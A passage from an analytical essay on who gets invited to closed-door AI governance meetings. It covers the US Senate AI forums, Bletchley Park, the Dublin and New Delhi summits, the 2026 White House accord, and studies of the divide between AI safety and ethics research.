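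### Warren's and Hawley's objections

The best-known critics of the first forum were Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat from Massachusetts, and Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, who both wanted to break up the largest technology companies. Warren told the Washington Examiner (*Schumer AI forum draws ire of Big Tech foes in the Senate*, 2023) that if billionaires wanted to lobby for rules to protect their "near-monopolies", they could do so in public. She pointed out that the Senate could already question them in hearings.

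Hawley, who boycotted the forum, called it "the biggest gathering of monopolists since the Gilded Age" (Confino, 2023, *As Musk and Zuckerberg visit the Senate to advise on AI policy*). He objected to the guests as well as the format. He thought the companies wanted to tell Congress how to help them make money, and he dismissed the inclusion of union and civil rights leaders as an attempt to improve appearances. Holding the forum in public would have addressed most of Warren's objection but only part of Hawley's.

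The ban on questions is hard to defend. Outside experts can't correct a mistake that a chief executive makes in private, and at the first forum even the senators in the room had to stay silent. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who later attended the second forum, told VentureBeat that people can be more direct in private but that there is "no accountability for what's said".

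Still, the executives' views were not secret. IBM gave reporters a preview of its chief executive's remarks, Axios obtained a copy of Mark Zuckerberg's, and Musk and Sundar Pichai of Google spoke to the press outside. Leaders from Microsoft and OpenAI also testified at public hearings that year. But an open format doesn't guarantee hard questions. When Sam Altman of OpenAI testified that spring, Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, praised him as someone who "cares deeply and intensely".

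Outsiders mainly missed the discussion that followed the prepared remarks. Jalonick and O'Brien (2023), in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Bill Gates huddle for hours*, reported that an attendee said there was apparently broad support for independent assessments of AI systems, but would speak only anonymously because of the forum's rules. The public therefore could not tell which companies supported these assessments or hold them to it later.

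### The defence that companies know the facts

Schumer argued that AI was too technical for Congress to handle without outside help from critics as well as developers. He compared the forums to the preparation of the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which funded American semiconductor manufacturing. In Axios' *CEOs tell senators* (2023), he said the committees would still write the laws, drawing on scientific and technical information from the forums.

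Other senators defended him on other grounds. Rounds said that the guests competed and disagreed with one another. Young challenged Warren and Hawley to say who was missing from the list. Bernie Sanders, a critic of large corporations, thought a dialogue was "fine", and the Republican Ted Cruz said that members of Congress could listen to everyone and make up their own minds.

Companies know things about their systems that nobody else knows, so a senator who refused to talk to them would write worse laws. This is a good reason to hear from them, but it doesn't explain why the meetings were closed, since an engineer can describe a system just as well at a public hearing. The executives at the first forum also made recommendations, which Confino noted "largely tracked with their companies' interests". Zuckerberg, for example, praised open-source AI two months after Meta released a language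 model to the public for free.

Stuart Russell noticed something similar at the forum on doomsday scenarios, where Schumer asked the guests to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. Russell told Miller that almost everyone who answered zero had a financial interest in the matter. Russell had a strong view of his own, having signed an open letter that year in favour of a pause in training the largest systems. Miller reports too few of the answers to check Russell's observation. Some guests at the same forum wondered whether companies such as OpenAI were exaggerating the danger to keep rivals out. Attendees said that the group quickly rejected the idea.

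Across the nine forums, academics as well as companies provided technical information. Cynthia Rudin of Duke University disputed the claim by generative AI companies that they can't train their models without huge amounts of data. Arvind Narayanan of Princeton said that some products, such as software that analyses videos of job applicants, don't seem to work for anyone. At the first forum, however, the only academic was Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher who had studied algorithmic bias. She told Jalonick and O'Brien that the organisers had taken care to make the conversation "as balanced as it could be", and that she had tried to emphasise harms that were already happening. Cynthia Lummis, a Republican senator from Wyoming, told Raw Story that she had learned at the forum that algorithms can reinforce discrimination, a point that may well have come from Raji.

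### Whether the companies got what they asked for

On 15 May 2024 Schumer and his three colleagues published a 31-page roadmap. They asked for $32 billion a year for AI research and development, and left most questions of regulation to the Senate's committees. Fortune (2024) concluded that the senators had "punted".

Miller and Hendrix (2024) collected the reactions in *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*. Arvind Krishna, the head of IBM and a guest at the first forum, praised the roadmap. Venkatasubramanian, who had hoped the forums would lead to research funding and protections for the public, saw generous spending on defence and "superficial lip service" to civil rights. Alondra Nelson, another guest at the second forum, complained of "a year-long, closed-door process" that had stripped out corporate accountability. Maya Wiley, a civil rights leader who had been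 at the first, welcomed the roadmap as a small first step but thought its focus on innovation and industry overshadowed the harms. Five days later, the privacy organisation EPIC and 52 other organisations and advocates released a "shadow report" in reply (EPIC, 2024).

The critics' best evidence is the money. After the first forum, Schumer said that one guest had called for $32 billion for "transformational innovation" (Senate Democrats, *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*). Eight months later, the roadmap had the same figure. He also said that the government needed to put guardrails in place, "maybe even more", but the roadmap is much vaguer about these. However, Schumer did not name the guest, who may have been repeating a figure already in circulation. Innovation was also already in the name of his plan, the SAFE Innovation Framework, in June, before any of the guests had spoken.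 And senators from both parties can agree on research funding more easily than on a regulator, whoever advises them.

The companies wanted different rules. Microsoft supported a licensing system for AI, and IBM opposed it. Michigan Public's *The who's who of the tech world meet with senators* (2023) quotes prepared remarks in which Krishna argued that licences would "inevitably favor large, well-funded incumbents". Hawley and Blumenthal had just proposed licences for high-risk systems. If Krishna was right, Hawley was sponsoring a rule that would help the monopolists he had complained about more than any other senator. The roadmap did not settle whether to require licences, so IBM could be happier with the result than Microsoft, although both had attended.

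A firm that wanted no binding rules did better. At the time of the first forum, Schumer was promising legislation within months, and Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Commerce Committee, thought it could be done in the next year. When the roadmap came out, the Senate Rules Committee was considering three bills on AI in elections, but *Senate Leadership Releases Sweeping AI Policy Agenda* (2024), by the law firm Mintz, called comprehensive legislation unlikely in that Congress. In October 2026, Mackenzie Austin wrote that Congress had still left a vacuum for companies to fill.

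Amba Kak and West, who jointly direct AI Now, called the forums a "stalling tactic" that had diverted the momentum for regulation into a process dominated by industry. This is right only if Congress was likely to act without the forums, which is doubtful. It had already failed to pass laws on social media before the forums began. Other senators also continued their own work in public. Blumenthal and Hawley held a hearing on AI the day before the first forum, and Hawley introduced a bill on election deepfakes the day the forum met. The forums probably helped get the industry's request for money into the roadmap, but the case that they prevented regulation is weak.

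### Dumfries House and the White House, September 2026

Three years later, company heads were still meeting powerful people in private. On 17 September 2026, King Charles III hosted a meeting about AI at Dumfries House in Scotland, the headquarters of his charity. BNN Bloomberg's *King Charles meets artificial intelligence leaders as safety concerns swirl* (2026) lists Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, among the guests. Buckingham Palace also expected someone from Anthropic. The king asked the guests to consider what "fundamental principles" should guide AI, and spoke of the need for "sufficient means of control before it is all too late".

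The concern about capture applies more to Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, than to the king. Narayan was at the meeting and has a part in making policy, while the king does not make the rules and, if anything, was lobbying the companies. For anyone worried about capture, what the companies told Narayan matters more than what the king told them, but the transcript that BNN Bloomberg quotes is of the king's opening remarks.

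Donald Trump brought together the heads of the companies that build the most advanced AI at the White House on 29 September, and they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement to regulate themselves. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, an essay published by Tech Policy Press on 12 October, Austin (2026) treats the accord as an example of what is wrong with how the United States governs AI. She argues that a few executives and officials are making decisions of enormous consequence in "backroom meetings", and that voters cannot hold them to account.

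Part of her evidence looks like capture. For weeks the companies had called antitrust law, which limits how far competitors may coordinate, the biggest obstacle to working together on safety. The accord then seemed to give federal approval for regular meetings at which they would set safety standards. Austin calls this something like "a soft antitrust waiver". Here the result matches the request more closely than it did with the $32 billion. However, the companies had made the request openly, so they did not need a private meeting to convey it.

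The rest of her account fits capture less well, because the government was also threatening the companies. Trump had warned them that he might use criminal and regulatory powers against them if they tried to slow AI development. Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson was at the signing, and the next morning he revealed that his agency had been investigating several of the signatories for weeks. Days later Trump put him on a new task force to manage the government's relations with those companies. Austin concludes that the administration can use antitrust law against any coordination it dislikes, including an agreement to slow down, while approving the coordination it likes.

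She also cites a poll in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards even if these slowed AI development. Her strongest complaint is therefore that officials and executives bargained with each other over a question on which the public had a clear preference but no say. That complaint holds whether the companies captured the government or were bullied by it.

Defenders of such meetings can reply that the people who build AI have to attend because they are the ones who must change what they do. This is more persuasive than the argument about technical facts. Congress could bind the companies without their consent, but unless it does, only the companies can decide to test a system before release or to report an accident.

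The Senate forums give this reply a little support. No company offered a voluntary commitment at the first one. But Microsoft announced measures against election deepfakes the day before the forum on elections, and on the day of the forum Meta announced that it would require advertisers to disclose political ads made or altered with AI. Both companies were represented there. The timing suggests that the invitation may have led them to make their announcements sooner, though an upcoming public hearing might have had the same effect. Miller adds that critics often see such voluntary commitments as a way for companies to avoid regulation.

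By October 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were going further and setting up a joint body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to coordinate pre-release testing and incident reporting. Austin says they modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. She objects that the brokers' system works only because a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. The AI companies' version has no overseer, and with Congress gridlocked, she doubts it will get one.

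## The objection that AI ethics researchers, workers and civil society were left out

Company heads got so many invitations partly because the organisers worried most about the powerful systems those companies were building. Another group of critics objects to that priority. They claim that by choosing whom to invite, the organisers also chose which harms counted as AI risk. The organisers invited people who feared a catastrophe and companies that might cause one, so in their critics' view "AI risk" came to mean catastrophe, while discrimination, surveillance and bad working conditions became a lesser subject called ethics.

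The objection is that leaving these groups out shaped the discussion, as well as being unfair to them. But an organiser might unfairly leave out unions and rights groups without changing what the other guests talked about. Or the organiser might choose the subject first and then invite guests to suit it, in which case a fairer guest list would come too late to make much difference.

### The pause letter of March 2023

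The two communities quarrelled most openly over a public letter rather than a closed meeting. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which had hosted the San Juan and Asilomar meetings, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. According to the text in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly, and laboratories and independent experts should use the pause to write shared safety protocols.

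The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Its authors, including Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, rejected the letter in a statement on the website of the DAIR Institute (2023), which Gebru founded.

They argued that the letter drew attention to imaginary "powerful digital minds" and away from harm that particular companies were already causing: the exploitation of workers, the theft of data, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also thought that talk of digital minds confuses people about who is responsible, which in their view is always the builder rather than the machine. They wanted laws to make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products produce.

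They also wanted different people to have a say, such as artists, gig workers, immigrants who face automated border controls, and workers traumatised by filtering the outputs of AI systems. They agreed with the letter that unelected technology leaders should not make these decisions, but they did not want academics to make them either, whom they described as "largely financially beholden to Silicon Valley".

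The critics' claim that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms goes too far. It warned that AI tools could flood the internet with "propaganda and untruth", as BusinessWorld reported, which is close to their own complaint about synthetic media. They also welcomed its proposal for watermarking. But they were right that the pause itself did not address the harms already occurring. The Future of Life Institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it was not asking anyone to stop using systems already on the market. Those were the systems that the critics said were hurting people, so the pause could have fully succeeded without helping gig workers.

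Mitchell complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said. Max Tegmark replied that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously, and that when the institute cited a paper, it claimed only that the paper's authors endorsed the sentence citing it.

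He was less conciliatory two months later, when Democracy Now! asked him about dangers such as biometric surveillance. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, quotes his answer: "once we're all extinct, you know, all these other issues cease to even matter". An organiser who thinks extinction makes every other risk irrelevant has a reason to give every seat to people who work on extinction, rather than also inviting people who study other risks.

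### Who was invited to Bletchley Park

The British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. A month earlier Matt Clifford, head of the start-up investor Entrepreneur First and one of the main planners, announced that there would be about 100 attendees, divided roughly between ministers, company heads, academics and civil society. UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023) reports that he attributed the limit to the small venue and the wish for a tightly focused meeting. Many start-ups and investors wanted to come, but Clifford said he would admit only companies "building the most powerful models". He denied that he was trying to "pull up the drawbridge" and said the aim was to scrutinise companies whose systems might be dangerous.

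In an open letter on 30 October, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners told Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, that the summit was a "missed opportunity". The letter was coordinated by the TUC, a federation of 48 British trade unions; Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data; and the Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights. The signatories listed in Cantwell-Corn's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* include the American union federation AFL-CIO, Amnesty International, Liberty and Privacy International.

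The full letter, which the TUC published, describes the summit as a "closed door event" that was too concerned with remote risks from systems built by companies that wanted to shape the rules. The signatories were worried about algorithms firing people, lenders profiling people unfairly because of their identity or postcode, biometric surveillance, predictive policing (software that forecasts crime), and pressure on artists and small businesses. They demanded that a wide range of experts and the communities most exposed to these harms get "a powerful say and equal seat at the table" at the summit and in the work that followed. They thought that dealing with present harms would lay the foundations for managing future risks, and they did not ask the government to drop the subject of those risks.

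The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 120 organisations as attendees: 46 from academia and civil society, 40 from industry, 27 governments besides the British hosts, and seven multilateral organisations such as UNESCO. It doesn't show how many people each organisation sent or how long anyone spoke.

The list only partly supports the complaint that AI ethics researchers were left out. About seven of the 46 organisations work mainly on severe risks or fund such work, including the Future of Life Institute, the Alignment Research Center and Open Philanthropy. At least six are known for work on rights or present harms: the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League, the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Mozilla Foundation and the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights. AI Now and Mozilla also signed the letter to Sunak. The list therefore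 fits the letter's description of civil society's involvement as "selective and limited" better than it fits the stronger charge by Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group that the government had excluded "critical expert and activist voices".

The complaint about workers is much stronger. The list includes techUK, a trade association for technology firms, but not one trade union.

Lack of space is a poor excuse for leaving out groups such as the TUC. Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?* put the attendance at about 150, roughly 50% more than Clifford had planned. The organisers also seem to have relaxed his rule about companies. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) counted 34 technology companies on the list, including Sony, Salesforce and Palantir, which were not known for building the most powerful models.

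Some of the guests also complained. Scientific American reported that 11 organisations in attendance had signed a critical statement, but the copy in the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023) lists seven organisations and five individuals as signatories. The individuals include Alondra Nelson and Deborah Raji, who had both been guests at the Senate's forums that autumn.

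Their demands were more specific than those in the letter to Sunak. They wanted governments to start by enforcing existing laws, then require independent testing of AI systems at every stage, make someone legally liable when things go wrong, and let regulators impose sanctions. They wanted researchers to study AI where people actually use it and ask whether a task needs AI at all. They wrote that companies should not be allowed to "assign and mark their own homework". They also admitted that they were "a limited few" who could not speak for the communities that AI affects.

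### What the guests discussed

On the first day the guests divided into eight roundtables. Four were on risks: misuse, unpredictable leaps in ability, loss of control, and the integration of frontier AI (the most capable general models) into society. The other four were on what companies, national policymakers, the international community and scientists should do. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) has a short summary of each, which the government discussed with the chair. The table compares these summaries with the harms that critics named in the two statements or to Scientific American.

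| Harm the critics named | What the roundtable summaries contain |
|---|---|
| Discrimination, for example in lending | Fairness, civil rights and "societal bias" in general terms; nothing on lending |
| Algorithms that manage or dismiss workers | Nothing |
| Biometric surveillance and predictive policing | Nothing on either, but a call to clarify how existing rules on privacy apply |
| Automated decisions about welfare benefits | Nothing |
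| Harm to artists | One mention of intellectual property |
| Treatment of data labellers, who prepare the examples that AI systems learn from | Nothing |
| Concentration of power in a few companies | A warning about the concentration of power "we have seen with the internet" |

Most of the entries on rights and fairness come from the roundtable on society, chaired by Marietje Schaake of Stanford, who also signed the critical statement. Her group's summary said that frontier AI posed "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality", and that governments should include a wide cross-section of citizens in decisions about its use. The group on loss of control was less alarmed than the critics' talk of apocalyptic risks would suggest. It concluded that current models were not an existential risk, but that nobody had enough evidence to rule one out for future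 models.

A guest may have raised predictive policing even though these summaries don't mention it. But Chinasa Okolo of the Brookings Institution, who attended, told Scientific American that the main conversations had left out the harms to data labellers.

A lender or a police force can do most of the things on the critics' list with ordinary software, but the summit was about frontier AI. The UK government first published the summit's scope and objectives on 25 September, and in early October Clifford was still talking about "very tough decisions" over invitations. The government's choice of technology, rather than the guest list, ruled out most of the harms that worried the unions, and the government then chose guests to suit that scope. A union official at the roundtable on misuse would have had trouble raising dismissals by algorithm without seeming off topic.

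Critics can answer that companies influenced the summit earlier, when its subject was chosen. Scientific American pointed out that the phrase "frontier AI" echoed the name of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own watchdog. This is weak evidence, since a government could use a company's term without sharing its priorities. Critics have a better case with the data labellers, who work on frontier models. Their treatment belonged on the agenda even as the government had defined it, but nobody at the summit represented their unions.

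Civil society was also better represented in the discussions than in the results. On the second day, Amba Kak of AI Now warned government leaders and company executives in person about "further entrenching the dominance of a handful of private actors" (Kak, *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, 2023). But the parties to that day's agreement on safety testing were ten countries, the European Union and ten companies (UK government, *Safety Testing*, 2023).

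### How separate the two communities are

If AI ethics and AI safety researchers rarely work together, an organiser from one field may not know whom to invite from the other. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure how separate the two fields are. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and then a language model to find the 6,442 that were about safety or ethics. Only 609 of these, or 9.5%, matched keywords from both fields.

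Roytburg and Miller then mapped co-authorship among researchers with at least two papers. They found that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same category. A chain of five or fewer collaborations connected 16.9% of pairs with one safety author and one ethics author. When they shuffled the category labels at random, the figure rose to 21.5%, so the real network was more divided than chance would explain.

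They also describe the links between the fields as fragile because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths from one field to the other. Most of this dependence on a few people would exist between any two groups in the network, since the figure was still 52.9% with random labels. The fields also overlap, as 51% of the authors with two or more papers had a mixed record. However, one keyword from the other field was enough to count as mixed, so many of these authors may have done little serious work in both.

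Silva used a language model to classify the topics of 69,290 papers from ten conferences over the same six years, based on their titles and abstracts. Safety papers grew from 0.5% of all accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, and overtook ethics papers that year. Of the safety papers, 11% mentioned harm that AI does to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black or African-diaspora communities.

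The count of zero safety papers naming Black communities depends partly on definitions. Silva defined safety narrowly, based on companies' own safety policies, and usually counted work on social bias in language models as ethics. The count would also miss a paper that discusses race only in its main text. Ethics papers seldom named Black communities either, with only 77 of 4,226 (1.8%) doing so. But at that rate about 40 safety papers should have named them, so the difference is real.

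To show why the separation matters, Silva also points to several studies finding that methods for making language models less toxic work badly for speakers of African American English. These failures are side effects of safety measures, yet the researchers presented and published their findings as ethics research.

Silva's figures are also some evidence against the argument that existential risk distracts people from present harms. As safety research grew, ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213 a year and stayed between 5% and 7% of the total, which suggests that safety did not take researchers away from ethics. But the critics of Bletchley were mainly worried about how ministers spend their time, and conference papers are a poor guide to that.

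In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 people who work on AI safety or ethics and interviewed 17 of them, mostly to find out why so few study AI's effects by collecting data from people. Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less than governance or social researchers did. But the groups largely agreed on how serious four sample risks were, including human extinction and biased decisions.

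The obstacles were often practical. One interviewee put the cost of a computational study at less than $1,000, while another had to abandon a $300,000 experiment with human participants after losing a grant. Some interviewees had supervisors who opposed such research. Several praised conferences that bring the fields together, but one thought safety still dominated because "the safety groups have money and presence". Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through one of these conferences, so people who want to work across the divide are probably overrepresented in their sample.

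None of the three studies shows that closed meetings caused the separation, and none recorded who had attended one. The two larger studies cover only papers from 2020 onwards, years after San Juan and Asilomar, so they have no earlier period for comparison. The separation could also have shaped the meetings, if organisers invited people they knew from a field that was already separate. The conferences in those studies accept papers from anyone whose work passes review. If researchers divide into two groups even there, closed meetings are not needed to explain the division. A better test would compare people who attended a mixed private meeting with similar people who were invited but could not come, and count how many in each group later worked with someone from the other field.

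### Dublin, October 2026

The Irish government planned its invitation-only International AI Summit for 14 October 2026, while Ireland was chairing negotiations over changes to the European Union's digital rules. The government expected about 1,500 people but did not publish the guest list. Carolan (2026), in *At Ireland's AI Summit, Tech Industry Dominates as Civil Society Sits Out*, reviewed the official agenda five days before the event and found that executives of companies and business groups had 37 of the 45 speaking slots. Seven went to European commissioners and Irish ministers, including the prime minister, and one went to a trade unionist. The agenda included no academics or civil society organisations.

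The organisers added the trade unionist late, after Irish unions complained in July that workers had no representative, even on a panel about AI in the workplace. They gave the Communications Workers' Union a ten-minute slot to share equally with an employers' group. A panel on health had three pharmaceutical companies and a biotechnology firm but no patients or health authorities. An organiser from the Communications Workers' Union helped set up a two-day Workers' AI Counter Summit, whose participants included Oxfam and the free-speech organisation Article 19.

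Dublin is a useful comparison because a focus on existential risk can't explain who was left out there. The agenda was about business and competitiveness, and Carolan mentions no session on catastrophe. Workers and civil society still fared worse than at Bletchley, where rights groups at least attended and one of their allies chaired a roundtable. Lack of space can't explain it either, since the Irish government had 1,500 guests. It seems that governments holding AI summits may neglect unions whether or not they are worried about extinction.

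### The right to invite specialists

Defenders of Bletchley can say that a meeting about one class of risk may choose people who understand that risk. The organisers of an earthquake conference don't have to invite road safety experts, even though road accidents kill people every day. A two-day summit that tried to cover biological weapons, predictive policing, loan applications and copyright would probably have made no progress on any of them. Clifford's wish for a tight focus was reasonable in itself, and anyone who wants governments to discuss algorithmic management can ask for a summit on that.

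This is a good defence of a workshop for forty researchers, but it is less convincing for an event with representatives of 28 countries, because governments rarely give a subject that much attention and may not do so again for the next one. The British government also called the event an "AI Safety Summit", not a summit on frontier models, and Sunak wanted Britain to be the home of AI safety regulation worldwide. A reader of the headlines could easily have concluded that AI's risks were limited to those on the agenda. In a joint statement after the summit, the Royal Academy of Engineering and three other national academies asked for systems to deal with both the immediate effects of AI and longer-term concerns about existential risk.

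Unions and rights groups also have something to add on frontier AI, contrary to what the defence assumes. Unions know about the working conditions of the people who label data and filter outputs for frontier models, and rights groups know how institutions behave when they buy a system they don't understand. Not all specialists in severe risk wanted a narrower meeting. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks, signed the civil society statement alongside AI Now and the Algorithmic Justice League.

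## The objection that the Global South was admitted late and given little say

Critics object that a few rich countries began writing the rules for AI among themselves, and that when they finally let in the Global South (many writers now prefer "the Global Majority"), they gave it little say. The British unions that the government left out of Bletchley could at least lobby it at home. A ministry in Lusaka or a digital rights group in Accra did not have that option, although the rules will affect people in Zambia and Ghana too.

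People on both sides of this argument often merge four things:

1. Being invited depends on the host, who has usually chosen the participants in the series of summits that began at Bletchley.
2. Being able to attend also takes a visa, money, enough notice and a badge for the right room.
3. Setting the agenda means helping to decide which subjects the meeting will cover.
4. Changing the result means getting something into or out of the final text, or getting a government or company to act differently.

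*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) uses "level of involvement" to mean a country's power to shape the agenda, negotiate, influence the outcome, and draft or sign documents. Signing doesn't really belong with the others, because a government can sign a text that other governments wrote. A long list of signatories is therefore good evidence that the host invited many countries, but weak evidence that they had any influence.

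### Who wrote the early guidelines

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 sets of ethical principles or guidelines for AI. Twenty came from the United States, including the Asilomar principles, and 14 from the United Kingdom. India and the United Arab Emirates had one each. No African or South American country had its own, though some belonged to international organisations that did.

The search covered only documents in English, French, German, Italian and Greek, and Jobin and colleagues warned that their results might be biased towards English. They would have missed a guideline that existed only in Spanish or Portuguese, so the finding is weak for South America. It is stronger for Africa, where many governments publish in English or French. The list also has no Chinese guidelines, probably more because of the languages they searched than because of a lack of Chinese interest.

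A United Nations expert advisory body examined which countries had joined seven international AI initiatives from outside the UN, including the Bletchley and Seoul declarations. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), found that all G7 members were parties to all seven, while 118 of the UN's 193 member states were parties to none.

| UN regional group | Member states | Party to none of the seven |
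|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 |
| Africa | 54 | 48 |

The widely quoted figure of 118 is therefore correct, but it partly reflects which initiatives the advisory body chose. Two of the seven came from the G7 and the G20, which a country can't join just by asking. The advisory body also left out UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and two resolutions of the UN General Assembly, where every member state has a vote. It counted any country that had endorsed a text as involved, so the other 75 countries did not necessarily have much say.

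### Seoul and Paris

Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the only African countries at Bletchley, and India, Indonesia, Brazil, Chile and the Philippines also attended. But none of the ten countries that the UK government lists in the second day's agreement on safety testing is in the Global South. The ten are Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

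South Korea and Britain organised the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, in the same way. According to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration on the first day, and 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement on the second. An annex to the leaders' declaration, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), lists the ten countries, which are the same ten as at Bletchley.

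The wider group did get substantive work to do. The 27 countries listed in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* included India, Indonesia, Mexico and the same three African countries. Their ministers agreed to work together on thresholds for when an AI system poses a "severe risk" and on guidelines for testing. China attended the ministers' meetings but did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). *The Future of the AI Summit Series* treats a set of safety commitments by companies as the key outcome of Seoul. Those companies came from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia.

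There is some evidence that countries in the Global South influenced the summit in Paris in February 2025. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, credits India and the African Union with an active role in shaping the outcome. It adds that a few countries still dominated agenda-setting and that over 100 had no meaningful voice in AI governance. The French government also set up a steering committee and working groups that included people from outside government. But any influence that India or the African Union had was over a declaration that Britain and the United States, the leading AI power, refused to sign.

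Britain, South Korea and France had led these summits, and *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) calls the absence of Global Majority leadership "glaring". It treats India's turn to host as a hopeful sign.

### New Delhi, February 2026

India's AI Impact Summit was the first in the series held in the Global South. Outlook Business' *India AI Impact Summit Extended Till February 21* (2026) put registrations above 300,000. *THE TALK* (2026), a bulletin by the Indian non-profit CUTS, described some chaos on the second day, when nearly 200,000 people overwhelmed the entry system. The Indian government kept the exhibition open for an extra day. Its Press Information Bureau (2026) described the summit as "a public moment" rather than "a closed room conversation."

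The summit was much less public on 19 February, when Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke to heads of state and senior executives. Panda (2026), in *AI Impact Expo shut to public on Feb 19*, reported that only invited dignitaries, official delegates and accredited media could enter. Gaurav (2026), in *India AI Impact Summit Day 4 to be invite-only*, described a looser rule that admitted registered delegates with valid badges. According to NewsDrum's *India AI Impact Summit restricted access for delegates for next 2 days* (2026), officials had also told delegates to leave the convention area by 4.30 pm, before Modi's dinner for state guests and business leaders.

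Whatever the formal rule, ordinary delegates seem to have missed the main day. Jeni Tennison heads Connected by Data, which helped coordinate the open letter against Bletchley. In the Deccan Herald (2026), she wrote that most attendees were "entirely excluded" from a programme with no time for dialogue or dissent. Security for visiting heads of state may explain some of this. Still, in the summit's declaration the participants describe gathering "on 19 February 2026 to hold the AI Impact Summit", which identifies the summit with the day the public couldn't come in.

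The New Delhi Declaration was signed by 89 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, slightly fewer than the "more than 90 countries" given in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026). Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reported 86 countries and two international organisations when the summit closed. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined afterwards, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

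*AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), the copy published by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, lists 87 of the countries. Twelve are African, four times as many as at Bletchley but fewer than a quarter of the continent's countries. The list includes all 27 EU members but not South Africa or Nigeria, although Nigeria had joined the agreements at Bletchley and Seoul.

Most of the declaration, which uses the word "voluntary" ten times, is about spreading the benefits of AI. The signatories "take note" of a charter on access to computing and other basic AI resources, a platform for sharing successful uses of AI, a network of scientific institutions, and principles for retraining workers. They also recognise a "Trusted AI Commons", a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and best practices.

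India clearly set the agenda. Hickok and colleagues, who are otherwise critical, write that India shifted the global discussion towards the needs of the Global Majority. They also credit the Indian government with giving civil society more room than it had at earlier summits. The government set up working groups and expert groups beforehand and included civil society sessions in the main programme. Hickok and colleagues' own side event drew more than 400 people.

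But they think this participation changed very little. Civil society could speak at panels but remained largely shut out of agenda-setting and decisions, which they call a "participation paradox". The government had granted it a place at the summit rather than negotiating one with it. Most of their evidence is about procedure. Civil society could not attend on the main day, and there was no defined route from its discussions to the decisions. A better test would be to trace proposals from the working groups into the drafts of the declaration and see which survived.

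India's success as host also shows why it is awkward to treat "the Global South" as a single group. Someone who loses a benefit because of an Indian government algorithm doesn't necessarily get a say when that government hosts a summit. Amnesty International's *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices of governments* (2026) describes how facial recognition and automated public services in India have threatened privacy and social protection, and led to discrimination against marginalised communities. It calls the involvement of civil society and affected communities on rights "woefully absent".

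### Visas, money and notice

Suppose a rights group in Dakar learns three weeks before a summit in Europe that it can speak there. It has to find the fare, get a visa and prepare a talk in what may be its speaker's third language. The consulate may require proof of funding, which a donor may not provide until the speaker can show that they are able to travel. A large company with a European office and a policy team can accept the same invitation much more easily.

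Five civil society coalitions, including the Global South Alliance, raised some of these problems after the UN's meeting in Geneva in July 2026. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), they asked the organisers to help participants get visas, especially those from the Global South. They also asked them to tell speakers once they were on the list, and to make any changes to panels at least two weeks ahead. Presumably the organisers were not already doing these things.

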